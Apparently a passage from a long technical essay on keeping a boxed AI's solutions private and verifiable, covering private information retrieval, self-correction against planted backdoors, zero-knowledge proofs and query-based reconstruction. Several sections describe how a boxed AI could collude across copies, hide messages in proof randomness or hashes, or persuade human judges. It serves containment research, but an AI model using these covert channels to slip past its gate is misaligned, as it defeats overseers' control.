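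With eight bits this is wasteful, since the user exchanges 18 bits to avoid downloading 8. For a million bits, Chor and colleagues would arrange the database as a square of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and use four servers. The user picks a random set of rows and a random set of columns, then makes a second version of each set by adding the wanted row or column if it is missing and removing it if it is present. Each server gets a different pairing of a row set with a column set and returns the parity of the bits where they cross. The parity of the four replies is the wanted bit, because that bit counts in exactly one reply, while every other bit counts in none, two or all four and so cancels. The user sends each server 2,000 bits instead of downloading a million.

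Arranging the database as a cube instead of a square would need eight servers, but two can replace all eight if each also sends every reply that three of the others might have given. The total communication is then 12 × n^(1/3) + 2 bits, or 1,202 bits for a database of a million entries.

All this fails if the servers compare their queries, because the sets {1, 2, 7} and {1, 2, 4, 7} differ only in the wanted position, 4. Chor and colleagues assume that servers will not risk this, since a server caught breaking its promise would suffer as a bank does when caught in fraud. But two copies of one AI have no separate reputations, and if one would share its queries, the other probably would too.

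Even if the copies want to collude, they need some way to exchange messages after the queries arrive. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) obtained positive results on a closely related problem, even for oracles that plot together beforehand, provided that they are kept apart afterwards. Christiano's genies might coordinate their silences by reasoning alike, but server A cannot work out by reasoning alone which position the user reversed in the set she sent to server B. The isolation has to last, because if records of both queries ever reach the same copy, it can work out what the user asked.

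### A single server

With one server, a user who wants perfect privacy must exchange at least n bits with it to read from an n-bit database, so she might as well download the whole database. Chor and colleagues prove this by counting. There are 2ⁿ possible databases. If there were fewer than 2ⁿ possible conversations, two different databases would sometimes produce the same conversation. Privacy requires that this conversation also be possible when the user wants a position where the two databases differ. She would then get the same answer for both databases, and it would be wrong for one of them.

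Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky found a way around this in 1997 by assuming that the server cannot break a certain kind of encryption. Many later schemes use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Suppose the records are 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the user wants the second. She encrypts each entry of the list 0, 1, 0, 0 separately and sends the encrypted list, so the server cannot tell the 1 from the 0s. The server multiplies each record by the matching entry and adds the results. The total is an encrypted 7, which only the user can read.

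The server has to process all four records, because skipping the third would reveal that the user didn't want it. Any scheme that starts from a plain copy of the database must likewise process every record, so PIR requires a lot of computation for large databases.

Beimel, Ishai and Malkin (2004), in *Reducing the Servers’ Computation in Private Information Retrieval*, studied servers that process the database before any query arrives. In the two-server scheme, for example, a server could split its eight bits into two halves and, for each half, store the parity of each of its 16 subsets. It would then answer any query by reading two stored bits instead of up to eight. With blocks of ten bits, the server reads a tenth as much but stores about a hundred times as much.

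The user can also do some of the preparation by downloading a digest of the database. *ZipPIR* (2026) compares several single-server protocols on a one-gigabyte database. The fastest processes 126 gigabytes a second but first transfers a gigabyte, the size of the whole database. Others process less than one gigabyte a second.

Recent systems avoid both the digest and most of the delay. *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) describes AltoPIR, a system that uses the small matrix-multiplying units inside recent server processors. The measurements below are for one gigabyte of data, split into 32,768 records of 32 kilobytes.

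| System | Queries per second | Time for one query on 16 cores | Sent by user | Received by user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InsPIRe | 28.3 | 315 ms | 392 KB | 96 KB |
| Valar | 57.3 | 20.6 ms | 280 KB | 152 KB |
| ReinsPIRe | 83.2 | 155 ms | 270 KB | 94 KB |
| AltoPIR | 2,013 | 13.9 ms | 192 KB | 112 KB |

AltoPIR reaches its high rate by reading the database once for a whole batch of users. The rate falls to 492 queries a second on an eight-gigabyte database. Kim found that a graphics processor ran the same protocol 2.9 to 5.1 times as fast, although databases of 32 gigabytes or more did not fit in its memory. *IVE* (2025) describes a design for a dedicated chip about 688 times as fast as a 32-core processor on databases of two to eight gigabytes.

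Computing resources are therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a solution that fits in a table. A graph with ten thousand nodes has about 50 million pairs, so a table that records whether each pair shares a colour takes about six megabytes. But a plan that reacts to 40 yes-or-no observations has to cover 2⁴⁰ possible situations, and a table with even one byte for each would take a terabyte.

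### Wrong answers and complaints

PIR does not guarantee that the answers are correct. Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues, in *Authenticated private information retrieval*, point out that in every single-server scheme they know of, a malicious server can choose exactly what the user receives by replacing every record with the one it wants the user to see and then following the protocol. Hiding the question therefore only stops an AI from choosing its message according to the question. In the two-server scheme, either server can reverse the user's result by reversing its own reply.

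Attaching a digital signature to each record lets the user reject a forgery, but her rejection can reveal what she asked for. If the server guesses that she wants record 4 and damages only that record, a complaint confirms the guess. If she keeps requesting the same record, the server can damage a different half of the records each time and learn one bit from whether she accepts the reply. About 20 such tests are enough to find the record among a million.

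This is a selective-failure attack, and *Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing* (2025) warns that adding checks to PIR often makes it possible. The attack doesn't always depend on signatures. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) describes a version for encrypted PIR in which the server replaces one entry with a value that makes decryption fail.

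Colombo and colleagues designed protocols in which the user's decision to accept or reject an answer reveals nothing about her question. With several servers, this works if at least one is honest. With one server, the user needs a short digest of the true database from a source she trusts. In their test on a directory of 3.5 million encryption keys, a lookup with two servers took 1.11 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds without the protection. The single-server version needs 30 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary PIR. *Information-Theoretic Authenticated PIR* (2026) gives multi-server schemes that resist the attack even if the servers have unlimited computing power.

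In the box, the gate could compute the digest when it accepts a solution and then leave storage to an untrusted machine. The digest proves only that a record comes from the stored solution. If the AI supplied a false table and the gate never checked it, the user would receive a false record that still passes the digest check. Showing that the record is true requires a proof about the solution itself.

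### Limiting what the user learns

Ordinary PIR hides the user's query from the server but does not protect the database's contents from the user. In the two-server scheme, a dishonest user can send {4} to one server and {6} to the other and learn two bits instead of one. AltoPIR, like most fast systems, is not designed to stop users from learning more than they asked for.

Symmetric PIR protects both sides. Part of the method is for the servers to share randomness that the user cannot see. If both servers add the same secret coin flip to their replies, each reply alone is random, but the flip cancels when the user combines the two. The user who asked for {4} and {6} now learns only whether the two bits are equal. This still tells her something about two positions, so a full scheme must also force her queries into the right form. Gertner and others did this in 1998. Chor and colleagues report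 that one run of the Gertner protocols reveals a single bit of the database, and that the extra communication grows only with the logarithm of the database's size.

Hiding questions makes it difficult for an operator to allow only invariant queries, because nobody can check a proof about a query that only the user can read. The simplest solution is to hide the question only from the AI. The user sends her query unencrypted to the gate, which checks the proof and then carries out the user's side of the PIR protocol. Alternatively, the database can contain only answers to permitted questions, as the table of pairs does. Symmetric PIR limits each run to one entry, but a user who can run it without limit can still collect the whole table.

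### Asking about random-looking questions

PIR needs a database that someone can write down. If the AI computes answers that nobody could list, the user needs instance hiding instead. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* describes a user who wants f(x) but lacks the power to compute it, and a helper who will compute f(y) for any y she sends. She turns x into some y, gets f(y), and works out f(x) from it, while the helper cannot work out x from y.

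For some functions, a random self-reduction can keep the AI from knowing what is asked. It recovers f(x) from the values of f at several other inputs, each of which is uniformly random when taken alone. Lipton showed in 1989 that every polynomial of degree d over a large enough finite field has such a reduction with d + 1 queries (recounted in Erata, Paradise and colleagues, *Learning Randomized Reductions*, 2024).

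Suppose the AI can evaluate a quadratic polynomial f in arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The user knows that f is quadratic but doesn't know its coefficients, and she wants f(4). She picks a random number r from 0 to 10, say 5, and asks for f at 4 + r, 4 + 2r and 4 + 3r. Modulo 11, these are 9, 3 and 8. If f(x) = x² + 3x + 7, the replies are 5, 3 and 7. Any quadratic satisfies

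f(4) = 3f(4 + r) − 3f(4 + 2r) + f(4 + 3r),

so she computes 15 − 9 + 7 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. A direct calculation agrees, since 16 + 12 + 7 = 35 also leaves 2.

Each of the three inputs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, so an AI that sees only one of them learns nothing about the 4. But an AI that knows the method and sees two of them, 9 and then 3, can subtract to find r, then subtract r from 9 to get 4. The user therefore needs three helpers that cannot communicate. With a boxed AI, she could get them by running one saved copy three times and erasing it after each answer, as long as no run leaves a trace in the box for the next to find.

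Few questions that people would put to a powerful AI are known to be polynomials. For four decades, experts had to find random self-reductions by hand. Erata and colleagues automated part of the search and found reductions for 64 of 80 functions from science and machine learning, including the first known one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve used in neural networks. These are mostly standard functions that any computer can already evaluate.

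Much harder problems can have the property too. *Quantum learning algorithms imply circuit lower bounds* (2020) cites one, due to Trevisan and Vadhan, that is as hard as any problem solvable in a reasonable amount of memory. But Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, a user who asks a single helper to compute an NP-hard function, such as whether a van can meet its delivery windows, must reveal more about the question than its length. The two results are compatible because a random self-reduction may require several related queries, which hide the question only if they go to separate helpers.

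Mu and Vasudevan, in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, extended the negative result to protocols that leak a negligible amount and in which the helper also proves its answer. Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1993) showed in *Instance-Hiding Proof Systems* that several separated helpers can give proved answers to hidden questions for a much larger class of functions, including all those computable in exponential time. The limit on a single helper assumes that it has unlimited computing power. A real AI does not, so homomorphic encryption may still hide a delivery problem from it, though this takes a lot of computation.

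### Removing planted faults without finding them

Random queries also protect the user from some wrong answers. If the AI answers the quadratic truthfully everywhere except at 4, the false answer rarely reaches her, because she asks about 4 only when r is 0. If a prime near a million replaces 11 and the AI gives false answers at any 5% of inputs it chooses, all three replies are true at least 85% of the time. If she repeats the procedure 21 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, it is wrong less than once in ten thousand attempts.

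Computer scientists have studied this technique, called self-correction, since the 1980s. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, applied it to backdoors, which are faults that a developer plants in a machine-learning model to control its behaviour on chosen inputs. In their example, a tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy. The seller has planted a backdoor that makes the model approve a return after a small change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". Earlier work had shown that detecting some of these backdoors would require breaking standard encryption.

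Goldwasser and colleagues remove backdoors without looking for them, using an idea they call canonicalization. Many different models may be accurate enough to pass a test, and the seller picks one for its own reasons. The defence turns whichever model the seller picks into nearly the same clean one, just as sorting a parcel list removes the AI's choice of order.

Their simplest method applies when the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To get the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x*, so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over all possible inputs. She queries the model at both points, fits a line to the two answers, and uses its value at x* as an estimate. She repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates. Randomized smoothing, a better-known defence, queries the model at points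 near x*, but an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy. When the points are drawn from the entire range, he would have to corrupt a large share of all answers, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect.

The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables, n, and the method needs no examples with known answers. Learning a linear function from scratch would need at least on the order of n examples. For polynomials of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on each line.

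These savings require a more accurate model. To guarantee a linear answer to within δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables, an answer accurate to within one unit requires a model accurate to within a two-thousandth of a unit. For polynomials of degree d, the error grows roughly as (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for 100 variables and degree 2, before constant factors. The attacker can still shift the answer anywhere within the error δ. If the noise in the true answers is harmless and the defender has some correct examples, an improved method for linear functions removes any systematic bias, though the attacker can still affect how widely the answers scatter.

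Another method cleans an entire model at once. It works when a few simple patterns in the inputs largely determine the true answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their weights from examples she trusts. The resulting model is almost independent of anything the seller planted.

All these methods require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can test with little effort. She must also know how the inputs are distributed, and the true answers must be close to a function of the right kind. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this last condition as a security assumption about nature, because the attacker controls the model but not the facts it describes. Christiano and others studied a different setting, in which the attacker chooses the true function and the input is random, and found that defence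 is possible only in some cases.

A risk score or a physical measurement might meet these conditions. A delivery route or a proof almost certainly does not, since the right answer to one problem is little help in finding the right answer to another chosen at random. The guarantee also assumes that the model stays the same from query to query. Each pair of random points lies on a line through x*, so an AI that remembered two pairs could find x* where the lines cross and falsify its remaining answers accordingly.

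## Proving that a hidden solution is correct

The gate can confirm that a hidden solution meets the specification, but outsiders may have no reason to trust the gate. Suppose a company's boxed AI finds a crew timetable that would save an airline money. The airline wants evidence that the timetable obeys its rules before it pays, but the company won't show the timetable until it is paid. The airline doesn't trust the gate's confirmation either, because the company wrote the gate. A zero-knowledge proof could convince the airline that the timetable obeys its rules without revealing the timetable.

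### Sealed colours

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover who holds a solution tries to convince a verifier who knows only the problem. The protocol is complete if an honest prover with a true claim succeeds with probability at least 1 − α, and sound if a dishonest prover with a false claim succeeds with probability at most β, where α and β are small.

The third property, zero knowledge, means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Cryptographers define this precisely using a simulator, a program that produces fake records of the conversation without knowing the solution. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) requires that no test can tell a fake record from a real one with an advantage greater than a small number z, even if the verifier breaks the rules. The verifier gains nothing from the real conversation because she could have produced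 an equally good record alone.

The best-known example is a protocol for three-colouring that Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised in the 1980s. Take the four committees with links ab, bc, ca, bd and cd, and a prover who knows a valid colouring. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and seals each node's colour in its own envelope. In software, the envelope is a commitment, which hides a value and prevents the prover from changing it later.
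2. The verifier picks one of the five links at random.
3. The prover opens the envelopes at the two ends of that link, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

An honest prover always passes. If a link is added between a and d, every committee shares a member with every other, and three colours are no longer enough. Whatever a cheat seals in the envelopes, at least one of the six links then joins two nodes of the same colour, and the verifier picks such a link with probability at least 1/6. The cheat survives k rounds with probability at most (5/6)ᵏ, which is about 16% after 10 rounds and less than one in a million after 76. For a graph with m links, it takes about m × ln(1/ε) rounds to reduce a cheat's chance of passing to ε. With 10,000 links and a chance of one in a million, that is about 138,000 rounds.

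The verifier sees only two different random colours in each round. The fresh shuffle prevents her from combining rounds to work out the colouring. The simulator guesses which link she will pick, puts two different random colours in that link's envelopes and fills the others arbitrarily. If she picks another link, it rewinds her to the start of the round and tries again. It needs five attempts on average. A cheating prover can't do the same because he can't rewind a real verifier.

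The same protocol works for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, because a program can translate any such problem into three-colouring. Practical systems use much faster methods. Many replace the verifier's random choices with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the prover's messages, so the prover can write a proof without interacting with the verifier. This is the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, and its security proof relies on an idealised hash function. Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* describes an alternative by the computer scientist Rahul Ilango. His written proofs can never establish a false claim. They have no simulator, but the standard axioms of mathematics cannot disprove that one exists, which Ilango argues is good enough in practice.

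### Messages inside a proof

Zero knowledge protects an honest prover's secret from a curious verifier, but it does not stop a prover from deliberately telling the verifier more than the protocol requires, as a boxed AI might.

In software, an envelope can be a hash of the colour and a random string of, say, 128 bits. The prover opens it by revealing both. The AI could replace the random string with 16 characters of text, encrypted to look random. If it puts the same text, encrypted differently, in every envelope of a round, the text gets out whichever link the verifier picks, and every check still passes. Over the 76 rounds, the AI could leak 9,728 bits, more than thirteen years' worth of Dalrymple's two bits a day.

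A short proof can carry less hidden information than a long one, but it can still carry some. For example, the AI can send a 20-bit message by generating valid proofs until one begins with those bits, which takes about a million attempts.

The simplest remedy is to skip the proof and have the gate release one bit, yes or no. This is enough for anyone who trusts the gate.

If an outsider needs a proof, the gate can write it, drawing the random numbers itself. Zero knowledge then helps the operator, because the simulator's fake records do not depend on the solution and a real record differs from them by at most z. The records from any two solutions s and s′ therefore differ by at most 2z. This is noninterference with a tiny error, and it holds even if s and s′ are not equivalent. The AI can still refuse to supply a solution. The operator must also choose the claim, because the AI could otherwise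 send a message through it, for example through the number in "a route of 212 kilometres exists". Many practical systems hide the solution only from verifiers with limited computing power, and the guarantee then holds only against those verifiers.

Writing a proof usually takes far more work than checking the solution, so an operator may want an untrusted machine, or the AI itself, to write it. The gate could supply the random numbers and require the machine to use them, but it could check this directly only by repeating the computation, at least for a random sample of proofs. The machine could instead prove that it used the right numbers, but that second proof would contain its own random choices.

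For some kinds of proof, including the widely used Groth16 format, the gate can overwrite the AI's random choices, just as the postal censor replaced a phrase with a synonym. A Groth16 proof has three parts, which stand for hidden numbers a, b and c, and the verifier checks that a × b equals a certain combination of c and public values. The gate can multiply a by a secret random number r and divide b by r without changing the product. In arithmetic modulo 11, for example, 6 × 10 leaves 5. With r = 3, both numbers become 7, and 7 × 7 also leaves 5. A second random adjustment changes c and keeps the equation true. The result is a random valid proof of the same claim, and this new proof doesn't depend on the AI's random choices.

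Matt Lepinski, Silvio Micali and abhi shelat took another approach in *Fair-Zero Knowledge* (2005). Several verifiers watch the same proof, and each wants to be sure that the prover is not secretly telling one of the others more. Each verifier first sends the prover a private message in a physical envelope. After that, everyone communicates in public, using proofs designed to leave only one acceptable message for each claim, much as pseudo-deterministic proofs leave only one acceptable solution. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, also from 2005, they extended the approach to other tasks in which every participant can see all the actions. Proofs without room for hidden messages are therefore possible, but these methods require a physical setup that few operators would find convenient.

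### When a person or a laboratory has to judge

In the cases discussed so far, a program could check the solution. Other solutions need a doctor or a laboratory, because no program can decide for certain whether an employee is fit to work at heights or whether a new molecule binds to its target. Chiesa and colleagues model the doctor or laboratory as an oracle, a function f that both the prover and the verifier can query. A public program D queries f about the secret solution w and accepts or rejects w. Chiesa and colleagues asked whether a prover can always convince a verifier that D accepts some w without revealing w.

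They proved that no general method exists, even if the verifier may work much longer than D. Their counterexample is a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, filled with random bits. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. Each row is like a molecule and each column is like a test, with 0 for a pass. Looking up an entry requires the row's label, just as a laboratory needs the molecule to test it.

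Each row has a 1/2ᵐ chance of being all zeros, so the table has one such row on average and none about 37% of the time. Without the label, such a row is almost impossible to find. If m is 100, someone who reads a trillion rows has less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of finding one.

Suppose the table has no all-zero row. A cheating prover picks a row w at random and runs the honest prover's program as if every entry in row w were zero. The verifier then receives exactly the messages an honest prover would send if row w really were all zeros. She must reject the proof here, although she would have to accept it if the row were all zeros. The two tables differ only in row w, so she can tell them apart only by reading that row, which requires knowing its label. She has practically no chance of guessing the label, so she must have learned it from the conversation. An honest prover's messages would reveal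 the label of a genuine all-zero row in the same way.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that, for large tables, three probabilities add up to more than 0.36: the probability that the verifier rejects a true claim, the probability that she accepts a false one, and the probability that someone can recover a complete solution from what she has seen. If the first two are 1% each, someone can recover a complete solution at least 34% of the time. The theorem therefore rules out even protocols that would let the verifier learn part of the solution but not recover all of it.

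The proof treats test results as independent random bits. Real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, so private checks may be possible for particular experiments. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every oracle.

The same limit applies to debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue before a judge and the honest one exposes the other's errors. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge can be treated as a single verifier, so a private debate would give a private proof with one prover and one verifier, which the theorem rules out.

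Chiesa and colleagues avoid the problem by having the oracle sign its answers. The laboratory returns each result with a digital signature that covers both the molecule and the result. The prover keeps the signed results secret and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a molecule and a set of validly signed results that D would accept. An ordinary program can check that claim, so ordinary zero-knowledge proofs are enough. The verifier needs only the laboratory's public key. To prove a false claim, the prover would have to forge a signature.

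The construction assumes hash functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. In a single run, a cheat may succeed with probability about 3/4. After 128 runs, which take 257 rounds of messages, the probability falls to about one in 10¹⁶. Chiesa and colleagues kept the design simple to show that it is possible, and point to modern proof systems that would make it efficient.

The laboratory sees every molecule and has to keep it secret, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results. The theory also assumes that the same question always gets the same answer. If a real test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad molecule each time it is run, a prover who tests the same bad molecule 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass. The laboratory would therefore have to record its first result for each molecule and return that result whenever the prover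 repeats the test.

Signatures help the buyer of a secret molecule much more than the operator of a box. The gate can't run a laboratory test or judge a patient, so when correctness depends on people or experiments, it has to show the AI's solution to someone who can judge it. The operator can still hide the solution from the public, but the judge receives a whole molecule or medical assessment of the AI's choosing, with no useful limit on the bits it carries. A doctor who reads the assessment could be persuaded by it, and a laboratory that makes the molecule has carried out one of the AI's designs.

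### Proofs about AI models

Much of the work on proofs for AI concerns a different claim, that a particular model produced a particular output. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A 2025 system, *zkGPT*, proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds.

Such a proof lets a customer confirm that a company did not substitute a cheaper model. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call the general tool verifiable computing, which shows that a program ran correctly on its input. They warn that people often use "zero knowledge" for any such proof that is short, although some short proofs do not hide the input. The operator of a box needs to know that the solution is correct, and it matters little which model produced it. Proving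 correctness often takes much less computation than proving which model ran, because checking a route, for example, takes far fewer steps than running the AI that found it.

In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) prove a narrow safety property of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone supplies to modify an existing model. A monitor may check the model's internal state, but it usually covers only some directions in that state. The monitor they studied on GPT-2 did not cover 640 of the 768 dimensions, and a malicious supplier could hide a backdoor there. Harmless adapters also use those dimensions, so activity there does not distinguish them from malicious ones.

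The supplier can build the adapter without a hidden channel, so nobody has to search for one. The adapter multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by another matrix B. The monitor applies a matrix M and can't detect x if Mx = 0. The supplier builds A as CM, for some matrix C, so that BAx = BCMx = 0 whenever Mx = 0. Any part of the input that the monitor can't detect therefore has no effect on the adapter's output. The supplier keeps A and C secret and proves in zero knowledge that A = CM.

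In tests, proofs took 6.4 to 48 seconds to produce and 96 to 347 milliseconds to check, and were about 6 kilobytes long. On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters kept 98–99% of their usefulness under the restriction. The guarantee covers only this kind of channel and only the declared monitor, so a backdoor could still work through directions the monitor sees. The supplier freely chooses the matrix B, which is public, so B could also carry a message to anyone who reads it.

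### Google's unpublished circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google and their collaborators used a zero-knowledge proof to show that they had a dangerous solution without revealing it. They had found ways to reduce the computing resources a future quantum computer would need to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much else. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had proposed such proofs for disclosing software flaws but had apparently tried them only on flaws that people had already reported. Google also consulted the US government, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

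Babbush and colleagues proved that they had circuits for adding two points on the curve, the most demanding step of the attack. One circuit needs at most 1,175 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates, the most demanding operations. The other needs 1,425 qubits but only 2.1 million of those gates. The full attack repeats this step 28 times, so anyone can estimate the total resources it needs. The team's estimate is 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates.

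To produce the proof, a public program ran inside software that proves a program ran correctly. The program simulated the secret circuit on 9,024 test inputs, which it derived from the circuit itself so that nobody could pick easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 2¹³⁰. An error rate below 1% is harmless because it makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

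The choice of claim revealed two facts about the method, but Babbush and colleagues considered both unsurprising. They also published a 256-bit hash of each circuit. If a boxed AI had written the circuit, it could have kept making harmless changes until the hash began with bits it had chosen. A gate could prevent this by adding a secret random string before computing the hash.

About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presents this false proof that a circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification code accepted the proof, but the circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could run it.

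The forgery exploited two bugs in the program that checked the circuit. The program did not validate the hidden file, so an operation with an invalid code could run without adding to the gate count. The program also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, so the circuit could erase a qubit in a way that quantum mechanics forbids. Google fixed the bugs, and its own results were unaffected.

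The cryptography correctly proved that Google's program had accepted a hidden file, but bugs in the program had let it accept one it should have rejected. A gate that checks an AI's solution could have similar bugs. Secrecy makes them harder to catch, because outsiders can't examine an accepted solution and see how it exploits them. Trail of Bits found the bugs in Google's program because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it.

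The secret did not last long either. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), written by one of Google's researchers, reports that about two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that needed similar resources. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, one of which described a more efficient way to multiply numbers in a different quantum algorithm.

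Gidney had expected this and now favours open publication. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem and that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. The announcement also tells criminals whom to threaten. Proving that a hidden, dangerous design exists therefore reveals useful information, even if the proof is perfect. This is only one case, though, and the earlier papers made the secret unusually easy to recover.

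### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld more when they announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, offer public proof, or disclose their methods or the exact timing.

Outsiders confirmed the finding through confidential channels. The companies had told the US government, which informed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Two days before the joint statement, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the affected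 algorithms. Everyone else has to rely on the word of the companies and the agencies because they have no evidence to examine.

Anthropic had handled another result differently that same week by publishing four papers on the newer encryption standards, one of which described a possible quantum attack. Cryptographers could read the papers, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that they concluded the attack posed no immediate danger.

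Some attacks are easy to verify without a zero-knowledge proof. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that when an attack runs in a few hours, anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys. The discoverers could even keep the code private and let outsiders test the attack by creating a new key and asking for a forged signature. A correct reply would be strong evidence that the attack works. This is query-only access to a dangerous solution, and the discoverers would have to refuse keys that belong to someone else. A small speed-up is harder to demonstrate. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it does.

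The discoveries of December 2026 also affect how far a verifier can trust a proof from a powerful AI. Short proofs such as Google's are sound only if the prover can't break the cryptography behind them. Babbush and colleagues note that a large quantum computer could forge their own proof, which relies on elliptic curves. An AI that can find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography might be able to forge such a proof without a quantum computer. The three-colouring protocol can avoid this risk by using commitments that the prover can't alter after making them, however much computing power it has. But a verifier with enough computing power could then open the envelopes and read the colours.

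## What users can reconstruct by asking many questions

Suppose a boxed AI searches an electricity company's network and finds which of its 10,000 controllers an attacker could take over. The company must keep this list secret, but its contractors need some facts from it, such as how many controllers to replace in each district. If only one list meets the specification, the AI can't signal through its choice of list, and every query about the list is invariant. But a contractor who is allowed to ask whether controller 417 is vulnerable can ask the same question about all 10,000 and reconstruct the list.

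Well-chosen questions can reveal a solution much faster. If a user can always find an invariant yes-or-no query that halves the number of remaining solution classes, 20 answers identify one class among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Even a narrow query language may not slow a user down much. Suppose a timetable assigns 10,000 committees to three days, and the gate answers only "do x and y meet on the same day?" Once the user has found one committee from each day, she can place any other committee by comparing it with two of those three. She can reconstruct the whole timetable with fewer than 20,000 questions, although there are about 50 million pairs she could ask about.

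Secrecy is therefore possible only where users need much less than the whole solution, which rules out the van driver's route.

### Learning a function from its answers

The number of questions a user needs depends on what kind of solution the box holds. Suppose it holds a formula that scores the risk of a loan from d numbers about the applicant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, with d weights and a constant b.

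The user first asks for the score when every number is zero, which gives b. She then sets the first number to 1, leaves the rest at zero, and subtracts b from the answer to get w₁. Repeating this for each weight recovers the formula from d + 1 exact answers, so 100 weights take 101 questions. Rounding the scores to whole numbers barely protects the formula if the gate accepts large inputs. With x₁ = 1,000, the answer is about 1,000w₁ + b, so subtracting the rounded b and dividing by 1,000 gives w₁ with an error of at most 0.001.

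Some solutions, like the combination to a lock, are hard to reconstruct by asking questions. If the solution is a secret 40-bit string and the gate only confirms or rejects guesses, each rejection rules out only one string, so the user may need about a trillion guesses. The computer scientist Dana Angluin analysed such cases in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). She called a question of the form "does x belong to the hidden set?" a membership query.

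Programs that return a next action often fall between these extremes. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed how to learn any machine with a finite number of internal states. The learner asks membership queries, guesses at the machine, and submits the guess to a teacher, who either confirms it or supplies an input where it is wrong. The number of questions grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the teacher's examples. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later reduced the number of questions to the order of kn² + n log₂ m for n states, k possible observations and examples of length m. For 50 states, two observations and examples of length 100, that is roughly 5,000 questions.

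A sensible gate would not confirm whether a user's guess at the hidden program is correct, but she can test the guess on random inputs instead. If it agrees with the gate on all 3,000 inputs she tries, she can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than one in a thousand inputs drawn the same way. This reveals the program's ordinary behaviour but can miss a special response to one particular sequence of 40 observations, so a box can protect a rare, unguessable rule much better than it can protect a general method.

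### Reconstructing a database from rough counts

The electricity company might refuse questions about single controllers and answer only questions about counts, such as "How many of these 500 controllers are vulnerable?" Exact counts give no protection, because a contractor can ask about a set of 500, ask again about the same set without controller 417, and subtract to learn whether controller 417 is vulnerable.

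The company could add errors to the counts. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large those errors must be. Their database is a string of n zeros and ones. A user can name any set of positions and receives the number of ones among them, with an error of at most E.

The first result concerns a user with unlimited time, who asks about all 2ⁿ sets and then looks for any candidate database that fits every answer to within E. She will find at least one, because the true database fits. Any candidate she finds is wrong in at most 4E places. To see why, consider the set of positions where the true database has a 1 and the candidate has a 0. The true count for this set is its size, and the candidate's count is zero. Both lie within E of the same answer, so the set has at most 2E members. The same argument covers the positions where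 the true database has a 0 and the candidate has a 1. With 10,000 controllers and errors of up to 100, she gets at least 96% of the list right.

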